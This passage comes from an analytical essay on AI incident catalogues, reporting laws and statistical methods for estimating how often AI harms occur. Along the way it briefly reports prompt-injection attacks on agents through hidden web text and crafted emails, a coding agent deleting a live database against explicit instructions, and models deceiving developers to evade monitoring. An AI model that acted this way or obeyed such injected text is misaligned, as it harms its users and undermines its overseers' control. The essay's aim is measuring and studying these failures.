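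The AI Incident Database might reject the ShadowRay case under its editors' but-for test, because the attackers exploited a missing login on machines that happened to run AI. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, whereas the AI Incident Database mainly covers harms that AI systems help to cause. The two overlap when an attacker tricks an AI system into harming someone, as in the Chinese tax fraud.

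By August 2026 ATLAS held 57 case studies and 170 techniques, according to EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset called the MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset, with 53.6% aimed at models themselves. Those 500 entries cannot all be published ATLAS case studies, so anyone who wants to use the percentages should first find out where the entries came from.

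### Faster case studies in 2026

Since 2025, MITRE has tried to shorten the time between an event and a usable record. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) listed faster incident sharing among the year's four goals. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) reported that during that phase ATLAS had moved to monthly releases and added more than 20 case studies, more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and a filter for how mature each technique is (covered in a later section). MITRE had also produced its first Rapid Response Report, intended to give defenders advice soon after a major AI security event.

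Cunningham and Dotter do not name that first report, but it is probably the OpenClaw investigation that MITRE (2026) published on 9 February. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers, where it can take actions and use other services without continuous supervision. The investigation covers four cases:

- On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and could read passwords for connected services.
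- On 26 January, researchers demonstrated that a harmful add-on could run code on a user's computer. The add-on reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- On 1 February, a researcher found that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over the computer.
- On 3 February, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden text on a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent.

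MITRE published its analysis six days after the last of these, soon enough to help people who were still deciding whether to install the product. The report also lists possible defences for most of the weaknesses, such as requiring a person to approve risky actions.

All four cases came from researchers. MITRE introduced them as "critical incidents", but PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record for the first case, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, is labelled "exercise". (ClawdBot was an earlier name for OpenClaw.) Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, all four would probably count as issues rather than incidents, so ten days of security research could add four cases to ATLAS without adding any incidents to the AI Incident Database.

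MITRE used these four research findings to judge which attack techniques are most likely. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) says the team had identified which techniques "adversaries rely on". The findings can show that several attacks pass through the same weak point, which is a good reason to fix it, but not what criminals do most often. Researchers look for attacks that are new and easy to demonstrate, while criminals may prefer older ones that make money.

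MITRE changed its release schedule and made it easier to submit cases during the period when the ATLAS collection of case studies grew. The collection would probably have grown even if attackers had done nothing new, so its growth does not show that attacks on AI are increasing.

Outsiders still cannot judge the coverage of MITRE's protected database, which holds incidents that organisations have shared in confidence. Cunningham and Dotter give totals for techniques, defences and public case studies, but not for these incidents, and MITRE does not appear to have published that number anywhere. Outsiders also lack a list of contributing industries and an estimate of what is missing.

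### Other voluntary channels

In its *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also invites organisations to report AI cybersecurity incidents voluntarily through a web form. The playbook explains how CISA shares such information with industry and government partners.

A newer tool, FLARE-AI, is meant for reporting flaws as well as incidents in any general-purpose AI system. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes how it would send a single report to everyone who needs it. For example, if a user finds a trick that defeats the safeguards of several chatbots, reporting it to only one company leaves the others exposed. At the demonstration stage, though, reports go only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

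More reporting channels give people more chances to report, but they make incidents harder to count. A company might report an attack to both MITRE and CISA, and a customer might report the same attack through FLARE-AI. Once MITRE has removed the names, nobody outside MITRE can tell whether its record describes the same attack as the others.

### Legal duties to report

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that also publishes the classification scheme for harm, recommends combining voluntary and mandatory reporting. The argument for mandatory reports is that a voluntary scheme misses the incidents companies most want to hide, and these may be the worst ones.

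The European Union, California and New York have all adopted reporting duties. The table's information on who must report, to whom and about what comes mainly from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, including McGregor and Mylius, 2026). The EU and California deadlines come from the laws as adopted, and the New York deadline is the one Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the law in December 2025.

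| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive cases | National authorities | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | Not required |
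| California, SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, a security breach or loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police | Individual reports stay confidential |
| New York, RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | The state | Individual reports not required |

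The EU has postponed applying its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, policing or medical care. Until those rules apply, the duty to report incidents involving these systems has little effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A serious failure of hiring software in early 2027 may therefore reach the press before any company has a practical duty under Article 73 to report it.

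Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws cover far fewer companies than Article 73 because they apply only to developers of the largest general-purpose models. A hospital that uses one of these models to summarise patients' records has no reporting duty under these laws, even if it is the first to learn that a summary harmed someone.

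The triggers for mandatory reports exclude still more incidents. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that the California and New York laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control. Sullivan & Cromwell's faulty court filing and Discord's mistaken bans would almost certainly not trigger a report under either state's law.

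With such high thresholds, a year without a report could mean that nothing catastrophic happened, that a developer did not notice an incident, or that its lawyers decided the incident did not meet the definition. A regulator can investigate which is true, but the public usually cannot.

The EU also has no mandate to combine its incident reports. Article 73 reports go to national authorities, while Article 55 reports go to the EU's AI Office. If the same model contributed to serious incidents in a French hospital and a Polish bank, each authority might see only its own case. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports can start individual investigations. The reports may therefore help to fix a particular product, but they are less suited to finding patterns across countries.

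California's law goes a little further on aggregate information, requiring the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report of anonymised totals for the governor and the legislature from 2027. If the office releases enough detail, this could become the first official count of its kind. But when only a few developers report, even a breakdown by type of incident could reveal which company was involved, so the office may have to keep the totals vague.

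Mengesha and colleagues concluded that, as of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. That is too broad, given CISA's form and California's older rule that companies testing self-driving cars must report crashes. But it fairly describes general-purpose AI, since most use of it worldwide falls outside any mandatory reporting scheme.

### What confidentiality costs

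NASA's two million reports suggest that confidentiality can bring in cases people would otherwise hide. But aviation had advantages that AI lacks. A pilot could report a mistake personally, and NASA could remove names from reports and still publish enough detail for other pilots to learn from them. An AI company has to decide as an organisation whether to share, and its report may contain trade secrets or enough detail for someone to repeat an attack.

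Secrecy also prevents the outside checking that makes public catalogues useful despite their gaps. When the AI Incident Database and the OECD disagreed about what caused Discord's bans, readers could compare the sources. If a company tells MITRE that an outside attacker caused a failure when the real cause was its own poor testing, members of the trusted community have no easy way to find out. A regulator with legal powers can demand the records, so mandatory reports are easier to check, even if the public never sees the result. Voluntary reports, however, are more likely to include small failures that no law covers.

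A sensible compromise would be to keep individual reports confidential but publish the number received each quarter, the number of organisations that sent them and the broad type of system involved. Readers could not calculate a risk rate from these figures without exposure data, but they could tell whether a drop in reports came from fewer incidents reported by the same organisations or from fewer organisations reporting.

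Even full access to these reports would help only a little in estimating the cost of false alarms. None of the schemes, as their organisers or the laws describe them, collects false alarms. MITRE asks for incidents and, in Liaghati and Baker's appeal for early testers, for successful attacks by a company's own test team. The appeal does not include unsuccessful test attacks, although these would reveal something about the safeguards that stopped them.

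The laws also mostly tie reporting to harm. The main exception is a clause in SB 53 that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that caught a model doing this might have to report it even if nobody was hurt. Such reports could eventually provide a few valuable records of monitors that worked. They would leave out attempts that fell below the catastrophic-risk threshold and all the harmless sessions that set off the same alarm.

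Some of the missing data probably exists inside companies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for something similar. Neither specifies how to do the analysis. A provider could record every alert from a monitor and whether a reviewer found it justified, or record only complaints, and the same monitor would look very different in the two sets of records.

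## Tests of whether case counts track real frequency

To check whether a catalogue's counts track the real frequency of an event, researchers need a second record of the same events that does not depend on press coverage. Most AI harms have no such record, but collisions involving self-driving cars being tested in California do. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires testing companies to report collisions within ten days and autonomous miles every year, with penalties for failing to report.

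*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this official record with the AI Incident Database. McGregor, who founded the database, and Mylius, who built MIT's tracker on it, co-wrote the paper, so rivalry does not explain the database's poor result.

### Self-driving cars in California

The study covers 75 incidents in the database between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 reports. No month had more than four incidents, and 57% of months had none. The DMV data contain 793 collision reports, with up to 22 in a month. Even if all 75 incidents were separate Californian collisions, the database would hold less than a tenth of those reported to the DMV. The real share must be lower, because the 75 include crashes in other states, Teslas under human supervision and a case involving the Waze navigation app during a wildfire.

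A database that caught only one collision in twenty would still track trends if that share stayed constant, because its count would rise and fall with the real number. Abraham and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between the database's monthly counts and the official ones, which is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It was 0.123, so the official count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the database's count.

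Slow reporting could have hidden a stronger link, so the analysis also shifted the two series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, which is still too weak to distinguish from chance.

Small numbers explain some of this weakness. Suppose companies report an average of nine collisions a month, typically varying by about five, and the database records a random one in fifteen of them. The correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.4, even with no bias. The observed correlation is lower still, but a monthly count this sparse could not have tracked risk well in any case. Totals over several years might track it better, but a decade of data contains too few such totals to test this.

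Reporting delay also distorts the most recent counts in any series. The average delay for the car incidents was 170 days, but the delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted has a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the average. They corrected the counts for the latest six months by nowcasting. If past delays suggest that only half of a month's incidents have surfaced so far, the analyst doubles that month's count. This assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, which is not the case when an editor searches old newspapers, as Atherton did for Kosovo.

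### Agreement beyond chance

The next test was whether the database could at least identify broad phases of risk. Abraham and colleagues defined six phases, modelled on how health agencies describe epidemics. They range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "endemic unmitigated", meaning a persistent problem that nobody has brought under control. A fixed rule assigns each month a phase based on how far its count is from the series' average and whether the count has been rising.

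The database and the DMV data gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Given how often each series used each phase, chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0.062 is barely above zero, the level expected by chance, so a regulator can infer almost nothing about a month's official phase from the database's phase for that month.

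The test was hard to pass because 46 of the 85 months could not match. The database had no incidents in those months and so received the label "no evidenced occurrence", which the official series never received. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 months would have given a kappa of only about 0.40, if the chance figure stayed the same. Of those 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from months in which the press reported nothing while companies kept reporting collisions to the state.

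Abraham and colleagues say the comparison covers 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. Their percentages fit 85 months (13 matches out of 85 is 15.3%), so the data probably begin in February 2018 instead. The conference abstract repeats the kappa but doesn't give the number of months. The agreement is so poor that correcting the start date is unlikely to change the conclusion.

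An algorithm that detects lasting shifts in the average found five in the official series and three in the database. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three shifts in the official series, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the database. Abraham and colleagues link them to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company.

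Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its officially reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But the average monthly count in the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because press coverage had surged. The rise was within normal variation, but the count gave no indication that Cruise's cars were off the road.

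### Dividing by miles

Dividing incidents by miles driven should distinguish an increase in danger from an increase in driving. From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with available mileage data, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The database has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count stayed roughly flat, while the fitted rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incidents people see are due to increased driving rather than increased danger.

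The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The p-value for the fall is 0.274, so if the true rate were constant, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up about 27% of the time. The incidents come from several states, but the miles cover only California. The 39 incidents also belong to the same press-based series that did not track official collisions, so a falling rate could reflect safer cars or journalists losing interest as robotaxis became ordinary.

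Even the raw trend depends on the method. A straight line fitted to all 128 months is flat (p = 0.775), while a count regression shows incidents rising by about 44% every three years (p = 0.007). Weighting the incidents by severity did not help either. The severity field that Abraham and colleagues used rates the effect on national security, and none of the 75 incidents received the top rating, although people had died in some.

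### Can experts read the records better?

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can learn things from the records that the statistics don't show. To demonstrate this, they excluded Tesla incidents and those outside California, then read the remaining reports for signs that a company had started, expanded or stopped operations. They picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that signalled its arrival in the state, and Cruise's exit after October 2023. They say the two Cruise events identify two of the most important turning points in the official data.

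The match is loose, because the nearest official turning points, December 2021 and August 2023, are six months and two months away. The Waymo event is too early to compare with the official turning points. The expert reading therefore found roughly two of the five official turning points. The algorithm also found two, and it got the months exactly right.

The experts wrote the paper themselves and knew the official data. They wanted to show what a panel could do without those data, and they deliberately left out company safety reports. But they describe no outside panel and no rule, set in advance, for what would count as a match. A fair test would give specialists the records for an industry whose official figures they had not seen, and make them commit to dates before the comparison.

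Abraham and colleagues also assume that no profit-seeking company makes its cars more dangerous, so that risk changes mainly with miles driven. This excludes the possibility that a bad software update makes cars more dangerous, which is one of the things a safety regulator most wants to detect. They concede that they found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

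I still expect a careful reader to judge frequency better than a count does in a case like Cruise's. The reader can learn from the reports that the company had withdrawn its cars, and so avoid mistaking the extra coverage for extra crashes. The study does not measure whether reading has this advantage.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

The second half of the study is about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI. No official body counts them, so there was nothing to check the results against. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Reports arrived much faster than for cars, and after 2021 the median delay was one day.

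There was also no equivalent of miles driven, so the study instead counted the stars, or bookmarks, that users had given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each star's weight halved every two years. A statistical model then predicted each month's incidents from the weighted stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. Months with more incidents than predicted counted as having excess risk.

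The algorithm found one important break, in March 2022. For the next 43 months, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline and did not return to its earlier level. The database recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before the break and 6.5 a month afterwards. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfakes have become an endemic problem.

It is easy to believe that deepfake incidents became more common, given the size of the increase. The more specific claims are less secure:

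- The date of the break moves to February 2022 or September 2021 in checks that vary how quickly stars lose weight. Abraham and colleagues link the break to two programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere they credit Roop with an explosion of deepfakes in 2023.
- They chose a model setting that fitted the data less well than another, because the better one left too little variation for the algorithm to work with. They report that the break appears with both settings.
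- They found a significant fall in risk after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, using three months of data on each side. At the rate of recording in those years, each three-month window would hold about one incident.

GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure. A person can star a program without using it, use it without starring it, or make a deepfake with a commercial app that is not on the list. In a finer division of the same data, February to September 2025 has the highest count, 13.2 incidents a month, but its excess risk is close to zero because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky per use or the number of stars had simply grown faster than the number of incidents.

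Forecasts from the same series diverged accordingly. Three standard methods projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month for the following year.

### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha, McGregor, Mylius and colleagues do not expect a catalogue to provide the rate of harmful events. Their method starts with a question of the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?", where S is the subject, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the harmful event and T is the period. For example, an analyst might ask how many wrongful arrests (R) occurred in a year (T) among Americans arrested (S) on a lead from facial recognition (O). To write the question, the analyst must define the denominator before counting anything.

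The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

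The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the answer. If both are usable, the analyst divides harm by exposure and classifies the result as one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure is falling | Receding | Concentrating |

To allow for error, the analyst puts a margin around each estimate, and a computer draws thousands of possible values within those margins to produce a probability for each trajectory. Draws in which a trend is nearly flat are counted as unclassifiable. When the direction of a trend is in doubt, much of the probability also goes to that category.

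Self-driving cars show how well the method can work with official data. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5. The method gives "mitigating" a probability of 91%.

The weak point is the 2025 mileage, which relies on two milestones that Waymo announced on social media and on the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, which is still below 9.4, so the fall does not depend on this choice. The evidence for a falling crash rate is much better here than in the study based on the AI Incident Database, mainly because the crash data come from mandatory reports.

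### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example in Mengesha and colleagues has no such official source. They ask in how many conversations each year an American user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

They first looked for a lower bound. A language model read each record in the AI Incident Database, decided whether it matched the question and estimated how many cases of harm it described. A program added up the estimates. For 2024, the model found two matching records, both of individual suicides, and the total was two cases. For 2025, it found 12 matching records, and the total was 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

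Six of the 12 records from 2025 concern individuals, and three describe safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three are composite stories about a general problem. Two of these account for almost the entire total: OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot personas that promote harm on several platforms. The model converted these descriptions of large groups into numbers of harms, which the program added to the cases of single people.

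The resulting 10,014 is not a valid lower bound, because OpenAI's statement describes exposure (users who show signs of suicidal thinking), not conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. The database's rules also generally exclude such aggregate claims.

A check of the OECD's catalogue gave far smaller numbers. The search matched 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing composite stories and duplicates, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025, with a total harm count of four.

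Mengesha and colleagues combined sources outside the catalogues for their main estimate. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate to all American chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gives about 4 million conversations with these signs in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

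OpenAI had also published tests of how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations about self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from these tests a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Applying these rates month by month gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. This makes the trajectory "mitigating". In the computer simulation, that label has a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium.

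I think a medium rating is too generous, because the two estimates are not independent. The harm estimate is exposure multiplied by the failure rate, so dividing it by exposure cancels out most of the user numbers and leaves essentially OpenAI's tests of its own models. The simulation still treats harm and exposure as separate estimates with separate errors, and neither margin directly represents the main uncertainty, which is whether those tests describe real conversations on every platform.

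Case counts may not track real frequency. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations chosen to be challenging, so the 60% failure rate probably overstates the rate in ordinary ones. ChatGPT's share of users also fell during the period, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. Safety could have improved on ChatGPT while getting worse on the services linked to many of the reported suicides.

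The example is still a good argument against using raw counts. The program's totals for the AI Incident Database rose at least 5,000-fold in a year, while the estimate of harmful conversations rose by 70% and the estimated failure rate almost halved. But the catalogue had almost no effect on those two estimates. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a lower bound affects their result only when it is close to the main estimate.

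### When the answer is to abstain

Three other questions were left unclassified. For facial recognition, the AI Incident Database had six matching records in both 2022 and 2024, while the estimated total of wrongful arrests was 6 in 2022 and 15 to 71 in 2024. Nobody publishes how many searches state and local police run, so it was impossible to tell whether the rate of mistakes per search was rising.

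Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in data from Verizon, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations contributed data. There was also no count of attempted cyberattacks, because failed ones usually go unreported.

The third question concerned deepfake investment scams. Matching records in the database rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with an estimated 23 to 970,166 victims in 2025. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose too, but many victims never complain, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Mengesha and colleagues abstained. Abraham and colleagues had assigned a phase to deepfakes as a whole using an equally weak measure of exposure, so abstaining would have been safer there too.

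If the share of incidents that a database captures rises from 5% to 10%, its count doubles even if the real number of incidents stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods, but this requires the bias to be constant.

There is little reason to expect the share of incidents that get recorded to stay constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, contrasts the fading coverage that Frase and Dixon described with an opposite trend in the AI Incident Database, where growing public attention to AI brings in more reports. The paper suggests that growing underreporting is probably much the larger effect, but does not measure it. If that is right, incidents could be increasing even while the count stays flat.

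### Existence, mechanism and lower bounds

Even with these results, a catalogue is just as useful for showing that a failure can happen. Sullivan & Cromwell's admission shows that invented citations can get through a leading law firm's checks, and that would be true even if the database had missed every other faulty filing.

Records can also show how a failure happens. In several of the reported suicides, the person had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. A developer can test its safeguards in very long conversations even without knowing how common such cases are. The explanation in a record still needs checking, since the OECD and the AI Incident Database disagreed about what went wrong at Discord.

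A count can also provide a lower bound if each record describes a real event of the right kind and no event appears twice. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from the OECD's catalogue, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that catalogues may record related events separately. Its total therefore counts reported incidents rather than distinct failures.

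The gap between a lower bound and the true number is usually unknown. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) used posts on X to collect cases of AI systems apparently scheming against their users. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, because many users do not recognise the behaviour or do not post about it, and professional developers may be bound by confidentiality. Only AI developers' internal monitoring data could show how much higher the rate is.

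The number of hand-checked OECD cases of chatbot-related self-harm rose from one in 2024 to three in 2025. Both counts are lower bounds, so they show that at least three such cases were reported in 2025, but not that the danger tripled or even increased.

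## Turning cases into threat-model priors

An incident catalogue can help someone write a threat model even if it cannot measure how often incidents happen. A recorded case can help them judge whether a path to harm belongs in the model, which steps it involves, how severe the result is, and how often it happens. The evidence gets weaker down this list, because each judgement needs facts that fewer records contain.

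A single case is enough to justify including a failure path in a threat model. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) includes the case in its catalogue of events involving AI agents. The threat model for any agent that can write to a live database should now include accidental deletion, however rare it is.

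A large set of cases can also reveal paths to harm that earlier lists missed. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, compared published lists of harms and failures with 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Based on the incidents, they added one new harm and several failures that come from how people use a system rather than how engineers built it. But both catalogues define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include slow harms such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, and a path with no recorded case may still be real.

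The steps in a failure are harder to establish. Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to record how agents fail, but for 390 of its 487 records the sources don't show how the safeguards performed, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all of them. An engineer can learn that an agent deleted a database, but often can't learn which permission or missing check allowed it.

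Severity is even less certain. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had been harmed, they imagined the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. That is reasonable for listing possible harms, but averaging such labels would overstate the typical harm.

The average also depends heavily on a few large losses. In a made-up example from Delegation Risk Framework's *Incident Database Integration*, an informal online guide, 60% of incidents cost $5,000, 30% cost $100,000 and 10% cost $5 million. The average is $533,000, and $500,000 of that comes from the most expensive tenth. A catalogue of 20 such incidents would contain about two of the expensive ones, so an error in the cost of either would change the average considerably.

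Frequency has the weakest support, as the comparison with California's crash reports showed.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, research papers and court records. They found 602 candidate events and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a link and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source.

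The registry separates realised harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking anything in the email. They called this a "real-world exploit", but Kumar and colleagues classed it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

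The core of the registry is 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. This excludes self-driving cars, attacks on AI systems that did not act, and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's advice. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. That share mostly reflects how the events became public, as the full set of 487 records shows, so it is not a good estimate of the chance that an agent failure causes harm.

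| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| A system failed with no adversary involved | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Someone reported a flaw through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Researchers gave a demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Researchers usually demonstrate flaws without hurting anyone, while accidents usually make the news because someone was hurt. The overall share therefore depends on the mix of research findings and real events. If security researchers published 100 more harmless demonstrations next month, the core share would fall from 24% to 19%, even though agents would be no safer.

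A few prolific publishers strongly affect the share of records with realised harm, which is 24% across the 336 core records. One independent research site supplied 75 of those records, none with realised harm, and removing it raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40% but leaves only 166 records. Because the share varies this much with the choice of sources, the original 24% is weak evidence about agents in use. Neither of the higher figures is a corrected estimate of risk.

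The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Realised harm appears in 8% of core records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. But more than half of the records for fully autonomous systems describe real attacks or accidents, while most of those for assistants describe flaws that researchers found. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of disclosure types, the shares with realised harm became 42% and 45%. Autonomy may still increase risk, but these records are not enough to tell.

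The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases that combines 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks. In each case, an attacker hides an instruction in the text that a tool returns to the agent. Kumar and colleagues matched the tools to the registry's twelve attack surfaces (the kinds of product or component involved in an event). The tests covered office assistants, browser agents and coding agents, but none of the other nine surfaces, such as agents' stored memory or systems in which several agents work together.

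InjecAgent also has no tests resembling the registry's 92 failures that involved no adversary, such as the Replit deletion. A test for that kind of failure would give the agent an ordinary task, a confusing situation and too much access, then check whether it did any damage. A developer whose agent passed all 1,054 tests would have learned nothing about this risk. This argument doesn't depend on how common such failures are, so the registry's bias towards published events barely weakens it.

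The comparison has limits. InjecAgent was deliberately designed to test only hidden instructions, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare the registry with other suites in the same way. They all work for Anaconda and disclose that it sells security products for agents, so it may benefit from evidence that existing tests are inadequate. One person made or settled all the initial labels. A second person checked every record but could see those labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

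### What ATLAS's maturity labels rank

MITRE's ATLAS makes a similar distinction between demonstrations and real attacks. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity for an attack technique:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an authorised test attack or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
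- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Cunningham and Dotter present the filter for these labels as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. The labels rank the evidence that a technique works, from the laboratory to actual crime, but do not give the probability that an attacker will use it. One attack is enough for the top label, so a technique that criminals tried once and abandoned gets the same label as one they use every day. A technique that is hard to detect could also stay labelled "demonstrated" long after criminals adopt it.

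The top label, "realized", also requires an attacker. The Replit deletion caused real damage but could never make a technique "realized", because nobody attacked the agent. A company that set its priorities from the ATLAS labels alone would therefore miss accidents. The labels are still a good reason to include a path in a threat model and to look for better evidence about it, but the evidence does not support converting them to probabilities such as 10%, 50% and 90%.

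### From a count to a rate

Estimating how often a harm happens starts with the earlier equation: recorded count = exposure × true rate × reporting share. Write E for the exposure, λ for the true rate and r for the reporting share. The expected number of records is then rEλ, but the actual number, k, varies by chance. The usual model for a count of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. Seen as a function of λ, the probability of k records is proportional to

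λ^k × e^(−rEλ)

The analyst also needs a prior for the true rate. A gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), is convenient because it has the same form:

prior ∝ λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

Roughly speaking, this prior carries as much weight as having already seen a cases in b units of fully reported exposure. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions to give the posterior, which is the distribution of the rate after taking the records into account:

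posterior ∝ λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+rE)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + k, b + rE), and its mean is

(a + k) / (b + rE)

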